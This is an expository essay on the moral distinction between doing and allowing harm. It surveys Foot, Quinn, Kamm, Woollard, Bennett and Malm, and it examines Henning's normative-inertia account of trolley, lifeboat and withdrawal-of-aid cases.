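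She considered another explanation, the doctrine of double effect, which holds that people may sometimes cause a harm as a side effect even when it would be wrong to aim at it. She objected with the case of a hospital that can save five patients by making a gas, although the process will release fumes that kill a patient in another room. Nobody would be aiming at that patient's death, but making the gas still seems wrong.

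In *Killing and Letting Die*, Foot described two rescues. In the first, rescuers are hurrying in a jeep to save five people from the tide when they hear of one person in danger elsewhere. They have no time for both, so they leave the one to die. In the second, they can reach the five only by driving over a man who is trapped on the narrow road to the beach and is otherwise in no danger. In both cases one person dies if the rescuers carry on and five die if they stop, but Foot thought carrying on was permissible only in the first.

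On Foot's account, people do harm when they start the sequence of events that leads to it, or keep the sequence going when it would have stopped. They allow harm when they remove an obstacle to a sequence or fail to stop it. This differs from the line between acts and omissions, since an actor who fails to turn up spoils the performance rather than allowing it to be spoiled. Foot thought the distinction matters because it corresponds to two kinds of rights. Starting a fatal sequence violates a right to non-interference, whereas failing to stop one violates at most a right to goods or services, which is usually easier to override. For example, we may not take a man's property, but we needn't help him keep it, even if his loss and our gain would be the same.

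Foot found it harder to explain the case of a bystander who can switch the points. Because he isn't driving, he would only let the five die if he left the points alone, but he would kill the one if he switched them. Foot thought he should switch them, because he would be diverting a fatal sequence, not starting a new one. Similarly, she argued, we may divert a flood towards fewer people but may not start a flood to put out a fire. This distinction fits the examples, but it doesn't explain why the man on the side track has a weaker right against a diverted tram than against a new threat, when he was safe beforehand and either would kill him.

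In *Who Turned the Trolley?*, Kamm (2013) raises a different problem for Foot's rule about doing the least injury. Suppose the driver will kill five people unless he presses a button that topples a man off a bridge and into the trolley's path. The rule seems to recommend pressing it, but Kamm thinks this is no more permissible than killing a patient for his organs.

Judith Jarvis Thomson had introduced the bystander as an objection to Foot, but in 2008 she changed her mind and argued that the bystander may not turn the trolley. She gave him a third option, turning it onto himself. Hardly anybody would do that, and she argued that a person who won't make the sacrifice a good deed requires may not impose it on a stranger. The philosopher Fitzpatrick replied that morality can't demand such a sacrifice, but that the reasons to save more lives remain. Thomson's later view removes the most awkward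 case for Foot, but it rejects the intuition that the bystander may turn the trolley, which most people in the debate had taken for granted.

Even if the bystander may turn the trolley, doing harm could still be worse than allowing it. Kamm imagines five people on each track. If killing and letting die were morally alike, it wouldn't matter whether the bystander turned the trolley. She thinks he must leave it alone, and Henning thinks the same when there is one person on each track. In trolley cases, saving more lives may therefore outweigh the objection to killing without showing that there is no objection.

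Quinn's counterexample to Foot involves a man who regularly lights an elderly neighbour's furnace before the fuel runs out. One day he rushes off to save some friends, and the neighbour dies of cold. He has let the neighbour die, although no fatal sequence seems to have been under way when he left. Fiona Woollard replies in her survey *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* that the order of events shouldn't matter, as long as the sequence is suitably independent of what the man does. But the neighbour's death depends on what he does, since he could have prevented it. In *Doing and Allowing, Threats and Sequences*, Woollard concludes that Foot's account is promising but incomplete.

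### A say over one's own body

Quinn distinguished doing harm from allowing it according to a person's most direct contribution to the harm. The person does harm if that contribution is an action and allows it if it is a failure to act. Foot's rescuers are driving in both stories. In the first, their driving contributes to the man's death only because it is the reason they didn't help him. In the second, they crush him by driving over him.

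Quinn made an exception for some failures to act. A passenger is on a train heading towards drowning people whom he wants to save, and he sees somebody tied to the track. He could stop the train but doesn't, because he wants it to take him to the others. Quinn counted this as killing, since the train is acting for the passenger. If the passenger had some other reason for not stopping the train, and wouldn't have minded if someone else had stopped it, he would only have let the person die. This is perhaps the least convincing part of the account. Whether the passenger kills depends entirely on what he wants, though he behaves in exactly the same way and the same train hits the same victim. (Quinn also seems to count every doctor who switches off a respirator as killing, unless he could supply the amendments he mentioned but never explained.)

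Quinn's account of why the distinction matters has been more influential. If other people may injure or kill a man whenever they would gain more than he would lose, he is safe only when his loss would be greater, and his own refusal makes no difference. Quinn concluded that such a man's body "seems rather to belong to the human community". For it to be his own, his say over it must sometimes override the greater needs of others. The argument also supports protecting people's choices, since they can consent to what would otherwise wrong them.

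Frances Howard-Snyder accepted that people's authority over their own bodies might support some special protection, but didn't see why it should be protection against being harmed by others' actions. Morality could instead give rights concerning the upper half of the body priority over rights concerning the lower half. That would be arbitrary, but people would still have some authority that greater needs couldn't override. So Quinn needed another step to get from this authority to the difference between doing and allowing harm.

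### What people have without our help

In *Action, Omission, and the Stringency of Duties*, Kamm proposes an "Entitlement Thesis" about killing and letting die. Relative to another person, you are entitled only to what you have independently of them, and they are entitled to the efforts they could make for you. Someone who lets you die deprives you only of life that you would have had through their help, whereas someone who kills you normally takes life that you had without them, even if a third person was keeping you alive.

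On this explanation, killing can be wrong even when it doesn't make the world worse. Kamm says that it would be wrong to kill a woman against her will even if death were in her interest, because the life is hers. *Intricate Ethics*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes Kamm's case for restrictions on harming as centred on the patient (the potential victim) rather than the agent.

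Kamm tests how strict a duty is by the effort it can require. A driver may be required to take a very dangerous road rather than run somebody over on an easy one, but needn't take an equally dangerous road to rescue a dying stranger. She applies a similar test to Rachels's story about the bath. Suppose the child could still be saved if we imposed a large loss on the man responsible. Kamm thinks we could make the man who tried to drown the child bear a loss as great as the one he threatened, but couldn't demand so much of the man who only failed to lift the child out. She concludes that the two cases differ. Someone who sees no difference between the men may not share this judgement, but the test at least separates how bad the men are from what we may demand of them.

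The account has a surprising implication for people who depend on us. If a woman is keeping a man alive and injects him with poison, he loses only life he would have had through her support. Kamm says this is clearly a killing but has practically the same moral weight as letting him die. People who feel that poisoning him is much worse than withdrawing support will find this hard to accept.

The Entitlement Thesis also can't explain by itself why a bystander may turn a trolley from five people towards one, since the one person has his life independently of the bystander. Kamm therefore adds a principle that, as Henning summarises it, a killing can be permissible if it results from an act that itself secures a greater good. The principle doesn't apply when each track has the same number of people on it.

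### Whose car it is

In *If This Is My Body*, Woollard (2013) tries to fill the gap that Howard-Snyder found in Quinn's argument. In her examples, a snake has bitten Bob, who will die unless he reaches a hospital quickly, and a boulder threatens Victor, who can't move out of its way.

| What Bob does | Woollard's classification |
|---|---|
| He doesn't drive his car into the path of the rolling boulder | Allows harm |
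| He pushes the boulder off the road, and it rolls onto Victor | Does harm |
| He drives his own car out of the boulder's path | Allows harm |
| He drives Victor's car out of the boulder's path | Does harm |

Like Foot, Woollard thinks that people do harm when their behaviour is part of the sequence leading to it. She adds that a positive fact, such as that the boulder is rolling, is part of the sequence, whereas the absence of something, such as a wall, is normally just a background condition. If Bob moves his own car out of the boulder's path, he contributes to Victor's death only through the absence of a barrier, so he allows the death. But if the barrier belonged to Victor, its absence counts as part of the sequence, so Bob does harm by removing it.

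Woollard argues that for anything to belong to people, they need protection from both "causal imposition", in which someone's behaviour affects what is theirs, and "normative imposition", in which morality requires them to put their body or belongings at someone else's service. A constraint against doing harm protects them from causal imposition, and permission to allow harm protects them from normative imposition. A car wouldn't really be mine if anyone could take it whenever this would do more good, or if I had to use it for other people whenever they needed it more.

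This explains why the line falls between doing and allowing harm, and not at the waist. My authority over my body lets me keep others from interfering with it, but gives me no authority over their bodies. If somebody with a spare umbrella lets me get soaked in a rainstorm, they may have been unkind, but they haven't infringed my authority over anything.

A critic might propose a different kind of ownership, which protects my body equally from harm that others do and harm that they allow. Woollard replies that others would then have to use their bodies to protect mine, and I would have to use mine to protect theirs, so none of us would be free to use our own. She concludes only that anyone who rejects the doing/allowing distinction must deny that our bodies really belong to us. She finds this denial highly implausible, but a utilitarian could accept it and add that society usually does best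 if people control their own bodies.

Guns raised an unexpected problem for Woollard's analysis, which seemed to imply that a man who shoots someone with his own gun merely allows the death. In most guns, pulling the trigger releases a catch that was holding back a spring, so strictly speaking he only removes a barrier that belongs to him. She answers that the catch also keeps the spring under pressure and so helps to create the threat, and she amends the analysis to cover possessions that are part of the harmful sequence. The amendment is sensible, but it was clear without the analysis that shooting someone is doing harm. A review of her later book, *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, argues that her account still seems unable to cover some clear cases.

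### Whether the line is morally empty

Jonathan Bennett distinguished precisely between doing harm and allowing it, and concluded that the distinction has no moral importance. On his account, people are positively relevant to an outcome if most of the ways they could have moved would not have led to it, and negatively relevant otherwise. I am positively relevant to a slug's death if I pour salt on it, since almost any other movement would have spared it, but only negatively relevant if I leave it in the path of a car, since almost any other movement would have left it there too. Bennett thought it obvious that the number of alternatives makes no moral difference. He suggested that killing seems worse than letting die because harm that most movements would avoid is usually easier to avoid, and that the two are equally wrong when avoiding the harm is equally difficult.

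Shelly Kagan attacked the distinction by looking for counterexamples to each way of drawing it. On one test, a person allows a harm if it would have happened even if that person had never existed. Suppose a king refuses food to his younger brother, who has squandered his inheritance, and the brother starves. If the king had never existed, the brother would have inherited the throne, so the test implies that the king killed him. If we ask instead whether the harm would have happened had the king acted differently, every preventable death counts as a killing. Bennett's and Kagan's arguments together suggest that defenders may have to choose between a test that matches our judgements and one that relies on something morally important.

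Quinn replied to Bennett with two cases about keeping still. In one, unless Henry moves, dust will settle and complete a circuit that blows up Bill. In the other, any movement by Henry will set off a detector that blows up Bill. Bennett's test classifies staying still in the first case as positive and moving in the second as negative, which seems the wrong way round. Quinn also thought that Henry may stay still in the first case to save five others, but may not move in the second to save five. If so, our moral judgements don't follow the distinction that Bennett called empty, so its emptiness doesn't count against them. But staying still isn't always innocent, as in Bennett's example of a person who finds himself sitting on someone's chest and will suffocate her if he stays there.

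Woollard thinks that even Bennett's line matters. Suppose Henry could move in 100 ways. A duty to avoid the one movement that would kill Bill leaves him 99 to choose from, while a duty to make the one movement that would save Bill leaves him no choice and puts his body at Bill's service. This is a good answer in ordinary cases. But in the dust case, a duty not to stay still would also leave Henry 99 options, so the same reasoning suggests that he must move, contrary to Quinn's judgement. Woollard uses Bennett's analysis as reassurance that some positive/negative distinction makes sense, without endorsing the analysis itself.

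Samuel Scheffler's defence doesn't require an exact line between doing and allowing harm. He argues that people who hold themselves to moral requirements must take special responsibility for what they do, because regulating their conduct is itself something they do. A morality that treated everybody's conduct only as a means to the best outcome would undermine that responsibility. If the argument succeeds, we need some distinction of this kind, but we still don't know how to classify Henry.

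### Demands to help

Woollard points out in a survey that without the distinction between doing and allowing harm, morality would be either far more permissive than we suppose, letting us kill to protect our personal projects, or far more demanding. Foot observed that hardly anyone thinks buying a winter coat with money that could have gone to Oxfam is as bad as murdering someone for the price of the coat. Rachels accepted the more demanding morality and suspected that comfortable people believe in the distinction because it spares them those demands.

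Defenders don't have to say that letting people starve is acceptable. Foot wrote that there is "surely something wrong with us" for doing so, and that we may be grossly failing in charity even where nobody has a right to our help. Woollard says that a person whose car is the only way to get a heart attack victim to hospital may have to use it, even if the car is seriously damaged. But she thinks Bob needn't give his life for Victor's, and that being required to would mean his body didn't belong to him.

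Someone can also accept the constraint against harming without accepting the permission to withhold help. They could believe that nobody may kill one person to save two, and also that the rich must give away most of what they have. Henning's defence of the restriction on killing does not protect the well-off from demands to save the poor. Woollard's defence does, because she thinks that things can belong to a person only if that person is protected both from harm and from demands to help others.

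How much protection it gives depends on who owns what. In a case that Woollard takes from earlier writers, an accountant is, because of a misunderstanding, about to sign away a tenth of your income to save people in a remote village, and you tell him to stop. On her view, you allow the villagers to die because the money is yours, but you would be killing them if it were theirs. Her account is compatible with different theories of ownership, so a wealthy person who relies on it must first show on other grounds that they are entitled to their wealth. Someone who thinks that the poor have a claim to part of that wealth could use the same account against them.

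Mogensen and MacAskill argue that the distinction between doing and allowing harm could be too demanding. Almost anything we do, such as driving to the shops, may eventually lead to harm that nobody can foresee. If doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, we should apparently do as little as possible. On their view, the equal likelihood of unforeseeable benefits doesn't remove the problem, because doing good has no corresponding special weight (reported in Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh 2025, *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*). Charlotte Unruh replies that doing harm is harder to justify only when it increases somebody's risk of harm, judged in advance. A trip to the shops that is equally likely to help or hurt any particular future person would then need no special justification.

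### What the distinction allows to change

All these philosophers can accept the symmetry requirement. Foot's verdict on the trapped man doesn't depend on who he is, who is driving, or how the choice is described. She denies that the two rescues are relevantly alike. In the first, the man needs the rescuers' time and their jeep, whereas in the second he needs only to be left alone. A critic has to argue that this difference doesn't matter, not just point out that the same numbers live and die in both cases.

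For the same reason, the distinction excuses fewer preferences for inaction than one might expect. The doctor who would neither book nor cancel the operation is dealing with one patient, who bears all the risks and gets all the benefits. According to Quinn's argument, that patient has a say over what happens to their body, which is a reason to ask what they want in both versions but not a reason to prefer whatever will happen by default. The argument also does not support someone who refuses a vaccine for themselves and so runs a greater risk of disease, because vaccinating them with their consent would not override anyone's say.

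These views also don't aim to protect the status quo. Foot's rescuers may let a living man die when they can't save everyone, and people may often let a rare tree perish to avoid a personal sacrifice. Woollard thinks destroying the tree is harder to justify, but she would permit destroying one rare tree to save several others, because only people have the kind of authority that rules out such exchanges. Unlike Cohen's conservatism, Woollard's constraint protects a valuable object from such an exchange only if it belongs to somebody.

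Sometimes people must act to keep things as they are. A driver whose brakes have failed may have to hold on to a tree to stop a light vehicle from rolling into a pedestrian. In another case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman has poisoned a teapot from which a man drinks every afternoon. He is alive now, but he will die unless she warns him. The philosopher Hanna thinks that she must warn him even if she could save five strangers from drowning instead, so her silence would be worse than an ordinary failure to help. Yet she may not drive over an unconscious person on a mountain path to deliver the warning, even if five people are about to drink the tea.

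Kamm's emphasis on the victim can explain why the woman must not drive over the person on the path, who has a claim against her not to be run over. It less easily explains why she must save the tea drinker before the five strangers, who are in equal danger. The obvious explanation is that she poisoned him, but Persson thinks there is something self-indulgent about caring more about the rights violations one commits oneself than about those other people commit.

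## The view that changing course needs a stronger reason

Defenders of the doing/allowing distinction look for something special about harming people. Normative inertia instead reaches many of the same verdicts by making the default itself a moral criterion. In the trolley case with one person on each track, the trolley will kill Ann unless a bystander diverts it, which would kill Ben.

### Malm's principle and moral inertia

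H. M. Malm proposed a principle of this kind in a 1989 article, *Killing, Letting Die, and Simple Conflicts*. In Henning's condensed version, it covers choices that affect who lives and dies but not how many, where all else is equal. Anyone who changes who dies needs a good reason. Leaving things alone is justified as long as there is no good reason to change them. Malm counts a reason as good only if no equally strong reason opposes it. The bystander has a reason to save Ann, but Ben's life is an equally strong reason not to, so the bystander must leave the trolley on its course. If it had been heading for Ben, the bystander would have had to let it hit Ben.

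The principle adds no value to the default. Suppose each life counts for 10. Someone who gave the default a bonus of 1 would compare 11 with 10 and refuse a change that brought a gain of 0.5. Malm compares 10 with 10 and requires only that the change be better than the default, so any gain is enough. On the usual view of practical reasons, an option is justified if the reasons for it are at least as strong as the reasons for any alternative. Malm departs from this view only in ties, where the usual view permits both options and she permits only the default. Henning finds a precedent in theories of belief. Evidence that is only slightly stronger for a claim than against it may not be enough to justify believing the claim, so how strong our reasons are and how strong they need to be are separate questions.

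Malm argued that without the principle, morality would let people exercise arbitrary control over others. Henning replies that this begs the question, since "don't exercise arbitrary control over who dies" means much the same as "don't change who dies without a good reason". Malm also argued that without the principle, people would be allowed to change who dies for objectionable reasons, such as an aesthetic preference. But someone can hold that no reason is needed and still rule out certain bad ones.

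Sartorio (2008), in *Moral Inertia*, argued that ordinary morality contains a pressure not to intervene when someone could divert a threat or a benefit from one group of people to another. This pressure can be a strict prohibition, as when diverting a trolley would save one person but kill another, or a constraint on how to intervene. Chappell (2011), in *Natural Agents and Status-Quo Bias*, a critical blog post, describes Sartorio's example of a constraint. A trolley will kill five people unless someone sends it down a track with three people on it or a track with one. Sartorio thinks it would be wrong to send it towards the three, but permissible to send it towards the one or to do nothing, even though doing nothing leads to two more deaths than sending it towards the three.

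Chappell thinks the agent ought to choose the track with one person, though someone who couldn't bear to do it might have an excuse for doing nothing. With one person on each track, he thinks either choice is permissible. We might wonder whether someone who pulls the switch for no reason has a grudge against the victim, but a grudge would reflect on the person and wouldn't show that the act was wrong.

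Sartorio's verdict about the five goes beyond what Malm's principle supports, because it allows people to leave things alone when a change would be clearly better. Sartorio also deliberately did not try to justify moral inertia, so by 2008 the idea had some persuasive examples but no accepted rationale.

### Ten banknotes

Henning tries to supply the rationale, starting with a case in which nobody's life is at stake. Joel is about to receive a $100 note as a gift. A machine will pick it at random from a pile of genuine notes in good condition. Just before the draw, Joel points to one note and asks the organisers to take it out. The request makes sense if he thinks the note has a defect, or if he enjoys being fussy. But if he agrees that it is as good as the others and still insists, he seems irrational, much as people are when they fail to take the steps their own goals require.

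Joel will get $100 either way, so it is hard to say what he has done wrong. Henning answers that making decisions takes time and effort, which economists call deliberation costs. Joel has created an extra decision with no prospect of gaining anything from it.

Joel could try to avoid the mistake by including this effort in his calculations, so that the planned draw is worth $100 and any altered draw is worth $100 minus the value of the effort spent thinking about it. But working out that value takes more thought, and it leads to a regress, because Joel would first have to decide whether the calculation was worth making. Henning concludes that a good rule for saving effort shouldn't mention effort. Under such a rule, people would attend to the outcomes and make a change only when a better one is available, since the improvement can then justify the extra thought.

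If Joel's only rule were to maximise expected value, he would have too many options, because the planned draw and all the altered draws are worth the same. A rule that also favours the planned draw leaves him with a single option.

### Rational Inertia and the two premises

Henning calls his rule Rational Inertia. It compares how likely each outcome is if the agent acts with how likely it is if the agent makes no further decision. Given the agent's background knowledge K, an act H *promotes* an outcome B if

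P(B | H and K) > P(B | K).

The act promotes B *at the expense of* another outcome A if, in addition, the probability that one or the other occurs does not rise:

P(A or B | H and K) ≤ P(A or B | K).

According to Rational Inertia, an act that shifts probability from some outcomes to others is rationally justified only if at least one outcome that gains probability is better than at least one that loses it.

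If there are ten notes in Joel's pile, each has a 10 per cent chance of being drawn. Removing one lowers its chance to zero and raises the chance of each of the others to about 11 per cent. None of those nine notes is better than the one he removed, so the request is unjustified. If the organisers had instead asked Joel to choose between the two draws, and would hold neither until he did, there would be no default and he could choose either.

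The table applies the rule to the trolley case and to one in which a lifeboat captain has room for only one of two castaways, Cora and Dan. The last column assumes that the bystander redirects the trolley and the captain picks up Cora.

| Outcome | No further decision | After acting |
|---|---|---|
| Trolley: only Ann survives | 0 | 1 |
| Trolley: only Ben survives | 1 | 0 |
| Trolley: just one of them survives | 1 | 1 |
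| Lifeboat: only Cora survives | 0 | 1 |
| Lifeboat: only Dan survives | 0 | 0 |
| Lifeboat: just one of them survives | 0 | 1 |
| Lifeboat: both drown | 1 | 0 |

Redirecting the trolley raises the probability of Ann's survival from 0 to 1, while the probability that exactly one of Ann and Ben survives stays at 1. Ann therefore gains at Ben's expense, and redirecting is justified only if her survival would be better than his. Picking up Cora also raises her probability of survival from 0 to 1, but Dan's was already 0. Her survival comes only at the expense of the outcome in which both drown, which is clearly worse. So the captain may rescue either Cora or Dan.

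So far the conclusion about the bystander is only that redirecting is irrational. Henning points out that a utilitarian could agree that redirecting is pointless and still call it permissible. His second premise, Inferiority Implication, connects this to morality. According to the premise, it is wrong to do something that would be rationally justified only if saving one person's life were worth less than saving another's, unless there are special reasons to accept that ranking.

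Together, the two premises imply that redirecting is wrong. Redirecting is justified only if Ann's survival is better than Ben's, so any successful justification would treat Ben's life as worth less. Leaving the trolley alone doesn't insult Ann in the same way, because it requires only that Ben's survival be no worse than hers.

Henning defends the second premise with contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if somebody affected could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. The philosopher Niko Kolodny has suggested that people can reasonably object to being judged inferior, apart from any other harm they suffer. If so, Ben can reasonably reject every principle that would justify redirecting the trolley. Henning's argument would also answer a common objection to contractualism, that it can't explain why we may not kill one person to save another.

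A bystander who redirects the trolley on a whim may sincerely think that Ann and Ben matter equally. This is compatible with the premise, which is about the justifications available, not what the bystander thinks. But the case shows how much the moral conclusion depends on Rational Inertia. If either choice in a tie were rationally acceptable, redirecting would imply nothing about Ben's worth.

Tooley's suggestion of tossing a coin is a harder problem. A toss would raise Ann's chance of survival from 0 to 0.5 and lower Ben's from 1 to 0.5, so it too would benefit Ann at Ben's expense. But tossing a coin is a natural way to treat two people as equals, and it seems strange to tell Ben that the toss insults him. Henning has argued elsewhere that rescuers in lifeboat cases needn't hold lotteries. Even if that is right, it follows only that the bystander needn't toss a coin. If giving Ann an equal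 chance is an improvement in any respect, the bystander can justify the toss without ranking Ben below her.

The rule also has a technical weakness. Suppose Ann can't get out of the way, but Ben would have a 1 per cent chance of jumping clear. Redirecting raises the probability that Ben dies from 0 to 99 per cent, and the probability that nobody dies from 0 to 1 per cent. Nobody dying is better than Ann dying, so redirecting makes at least one outcome more likely that is better than the outcome it replaces, and Rational Inertia no longer counts against it. Henning deliberately chose a weak condition, which he presents as necessary but not sufficient for a rational choice. Still, a slim chance of escape shouldn't remove the restriction on killing Ben. A revised rule could compare the whole prospects, but it would then need to treat a 1 per cent difference as too small to matter.

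### An alternative that assumes equivalence

In *Frowe's Machine Cases*, Simkulet (2015) reaches Henning's verdict while accepting that killing and letting die are morally equivalent. He argues that the two possible deaths in Tooley's machine are equally bad, so a passer-by has no reason to press the button that would kill John instead of Mary. Pressing it, he says, wastes effort and treats matters of life and death irreverently. He imagines a passer-by who enjoys such control and presses the button twice, leaving the gas aimed at its original target. He thinks she is plainly to blame even though she has changed nothing.

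The symmetry view can therefore allow some preference for the default. But Henning's objection to Malm applies here too, because pressing the button without a reason is irreverent only if pressing it needs a reason. The passer-by who presses it twice seems better evidence for Chappell's point that we can condemn someone's attitude without condemning the outcome they chose. The appeal to wasted effort also fails when leaving the button alone would take more effort than pressing it.

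### Preventing a killing

Suppose a villain set the trolley moving to kill Ann. The bystander must choose between killing Ben and letting the villain kill Ann. Thomson judged that redirecting the trolley is still wrong, and Henning agrees. He is also inclined to say the same when the bystander is herself the villain, who has changed her mind but can save Ann only by killing Ben. Her attack on Ann has not made Ben any more liable to be killed.

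Defenders of the doing/allowing distinction can explain the ordinary bystander case by saying that people should be especially concerned about the harm they do themselves. This doesn't help with the repentant villain, who will have killed somebody whichever track she chooses. They would have to add that she should be especially concerned about what she does *now*, and Henning thinks nobody has explained why an earlier act whose victim is still alive should concern her less. Normative inertia doesn't require this addition. Once the trolley is on its way, Ann's death is the default, whoever caused it. Ann has a serious complaint about the attack, but that doesn't entitle her to say it would be better if Ben died.

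The same reasoning settles a case that Foot's rule leaves open. A driver whose tram will kill one person on either track violates a negative duty whichever track the tram takes, and the injuries are equal, so the instruction to do the least injury favours neither track. On Henning's view, the driver should stay on course.

### Withdrawing aid

Philosophers have had trouble deciding whether someone who takes away help is killing or letting die. Henning compares two cases in which one trolley is heading towards a stranger and another towards a bystander's friend on a separate track. In the first case, a boulder already lies on the stranger's track and will stop the trolley. The bystander could save the friend only by moving the boulder to the friend's track. In the second case, the bystander has just lifted the boulder onto the stranger's track, and seconds later notices the friend. Henning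 thinks it is wrong to move the boulder in the first case but permissible in the second, although the bystander would make the same movements and the stranger would die in both.

McMahan had distinguished killing from letting die by who provided the aid and whether it was already working. People let someone die if they withdraw their own aid while it is still in progress or before it takes effect, provided they didn't cause the need for it. People who remove aid that somebody else provided, or that already works without further contribution from them, normally kill. So moving the boulder that was there all along is killing, while moving one's own boulder before the trolley reaches it is letting die.

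This matches many people's intuitions, but critics have doubted that the distinction has the right basis. If the boulder needs no further effort to work, the two cases seem to differ only in who put it there, and the philosopher Hanna has questioned why a person's own past behaviour should matter so much. *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* (2005) raises a different objection. McMahan counts aid as still in progress if it uses resources that properly belong to the provider, such as a machine the provider needs for something else, even when no further action is necessary. But whether resources properly belong to someone is a moral question, and if the classification depends on what providers are entitled to do, it can't explain why they may do it. McMahan himself had warned that the intuitions behind the distinction may not be as well grounded as one could wish.

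Henning's explanation depends on what the bystander knew. Before anyone moves the boulder in the second case, both people will die by default, so the situation resembles the lifeboat case and the bystander may save either. Once the boulder is on the stranger's track, the stranger's survival is the default, and Rational Inertia appears to forbid changing it. But Rational Inertia is meant to prevent pointless deliberation, so it should not apply when unexpected information might make more deliberation worthwhile. Once the bystander notices the friend, the rule no longer applies, and the bystander can choose again as if for the first time.

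On this account, a bystander who knew about both people from the start and chose to save the stranger is not permitted to change their mind. McMahan's criterion seems to permit the change, because the boulder is still the bystander's own and hasn't yet stopped anything. The table compares the two accounts, and its last row adds a case in which the bystander first sees that the boulder will save the stranger and only then notices the friend.

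| Who put the boulder there | When the bystander learns about the friend | Moving it, on McMahan's criterion | Moving it, on Henning's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody; it was there already | At the start | Killing | Wrong |
| The bystander | After placing it | Letting die | Permissible |
| The bystander | Before placing it | Letting die | Wrong |
| Nobody; it was there already | After seeing that the stranger is safe | Killing | Permissible, if any new information suspends the rule |

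The last row is a problem for Henning, since it is hard to believe that the order in which the bystander looks at the tracks could make the difference. The same problem arises in the original trolley case. Suppose the bystander sees the trolley rolling towards Ann and notices the switch only afterwards. The switch is also unexpected information about a further option, and if such information suspends the rule, the bystander may kill Ben to save Ann. Henning could reply that new information matters only to someone who has already made a decision about the boulder. But then it matters again who put the boulder there, which he hoped to avoid.

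Henning's premises give a more plausible result in a medical example from *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid*. A machine gives a dying patient a drug to which his body has adapted, so the shock of switching it off would kill him. His doctors discover that the drug isn't prolonging his life. In a few minutes he will fall into a coma and die without waking. If they switch the machine off then, the shock will kill him, but he will lose no conscious life. This would be a killing, yet it seems unreasonable to forbid it. On Henning's account, switching the machine off is pointless if it brings no benefit, but that doesn't make it wrong, because nobody is ranking one person's life below another's. If it would be slightly better for the patient, it is also rational. The same goes for cancelling Thursday's operation when the reasons for and against it are balanced.

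### Where letting die is just as bad

Normative inertia doesn't imply that letting people die is generally less bad than killing them. If everybody could have survived without any sacrifice, that alone makes either one wrong. Henning notes that a person who is killed has an additional complaint, because somebody has changed the course of events in a way that treats their death as preferable. But he thinks this makes no real difference when the complaint that everybody could have survived is already sufficient.

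The starving are in the same position as Ann when the side track is empty. Their death is the default, but feeding them would be an improvement, so the rule doesn't prevent it. Henning leaves readers to decide whether this is a flaw.

The rule doesn't favour inactivity either. Suppose a bystander could redirect the trolley only by holding their breath for 35 seconds. The default is to go on breathing, so holding their breath is the change that needs a reason. Malm had shown that moral duties in general don't follow the distinction between acting and refraining. In one of her examples, a woman is sunbathing in a boat that drifts towards a man on a sailboard. The woman must row out of the way, or she will kill him by doing nothing.

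Another pair of Malm's examples shows a difference that inertia doesn't explain. Smith, a professional quarterback, is driving down an icy hill and sees a man lying unconscious in the road. If he brakes, he will crash and need a cane for the rest of his life, so he drives over the man. Jones, also a quarterback, could stop for a man bleeding to death beside the road, but only by crashing in the same way, and he drives on. Most people would blame Smith more. In both cases, though, the man will die if the driver makes no further decision, and braking would replace a death with a leg injury. Rational Inertia permits braking in both cases and doesn't distinguish between the two drivers.

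Malm's own account distinguishes Smith from Jones. She argues that a duty not to harm is stricter than a duty to prevent harm, in the sense that some reasons can justify or excuse breaking only the second, and no reasons can justify or excuse breaking only the first. The risk to his legs may excuse Jones but can't excuse Smith. Where no reason supports either act, the two are equally bad. For example, letting a machine crush a child is no better than starting the machine if the motive in both cases is curiosity about how flat a person can be. Someone who wants to condemn Smith more than Jones therefore needs the doing/allowing distinction, or something like it, as well as inertia.

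### Friends, sore throats and larger numbers

If any improvement can justify a change, the view needs to limit what counts as an improvement. Suppose Ann is the bystander's friend. Saving her would hardly be irrational in the way that Joel's request was, but most people who accept a restriction on killing think that we may not kill a stranger to save a friend. Henning answers that a personal tie is a reason here only if other people should accept it as one. Ben needn't accept that he should die because Ann and the bystander are friends, since he has friends too, who aren't at the switch. In the lifeboat, by contrast, the captain may choose a friend, since no rescue has to be better than the alternative.

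Henning also considers an example from Kamm in which redirecting the trolley would cure somebody's sore throat as well as saving Ann. The cure is a real benefit, so the outcome looks slightly better, but it seems outrageous to kill Ben for it. One possible reply is that two people's lives are only ever "on a par", never exactly equal in value, so a small bonus on one side doesn't make that side better. (Someone torn between two very different careers may remain torn after a small rise in one of the salaries.) Kamm herself replies that Ann and Ben may each reasonably prefer to survive, even if an impartial observer would see a slight advantage in one outcome. A change counts as better only if it is better once we have taken these points of view into account, and we can't expect Ben to agree that a sore throat should decide the matter. Henning doesn't choose between the replies. Either would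 also help with Ben's 1 per cent chance of jumping clear, if Henning's rule compared whole prospects.

With five people in Ann's position, the answer depends on whether five deaths are worse than one. If they are, Henning's premises permit redirecting the trolley. They would also permit pushing a man off a footbridge to stop it, because that too is a change for the better. Anyone who objects to the push needs a further principle. Henning doesn't consider this a failure, because the footbridge puzzle compares two killings and no account of killing and letting die could solve it alone.

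Henning leans towards denying that the survival of the five is better in the relevant sense, which leads to Thomson's late view that the bystander may not turn the trolley even to save the five. He thinks numbers can still matter in a lifeboat. All the castaways want the captain to rescue somebody, so the captain should be guided by how they would vote, and this will often favour the larger group. The person on the side track has no such interest in anyone deciding. Readers who feel sure that the bystander may save the five can reject this part of Henning's view and keep his two premises.

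### Whether deliberation costs can carry the argument

Henning appeals to the effort of deliberating only to justify a general rule about all kinds of choices, so he isn't weighing a few seconds' thought against a life. But this makes the prohibition on killing Ben depend on a rule whose purpose is to save people effort. The rule would have no purpose for a bystander who could deliberate instantly and without tiring, yet hardly anyone who thinks it is wrong to redirect the trolley would make an exception for her. This suggests that the restriction, if genuine, has some other source.

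The philosopher Podgorski has proposed that inertia gives us a reason not to reopen a question once we have settled on a belief, but that the old belief loses its privilege if we do reopen it. Henning rejects the corresponding view of action as too weak, because it would let Joel admit that he shouldn't have raised the subject of the notes and still ask for that note to be replaced. Henning therefore builds inertia into the standard that a change has to meet, and that standard stays the same once the bystander starts deliberating. He adds that keeping track of separate reasons for and against deliberating would take more thought.

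Joel's second request does sound absurd, but the effort of deliberating no longer explains why, since he has already made it. Similarly, drivers have good reason to adopt a rule of stopping at red lights, but someone may still wonder what is irrational about running one at an empty crossroads in the middle of the night. The argument from the effort of deliberating makes a good case for a habit of leaving ties alone, but a weaker case that every departure from the habit is irrational. Henning needs the stronger claim, because his charge that redirecting insults Ben depends on it.

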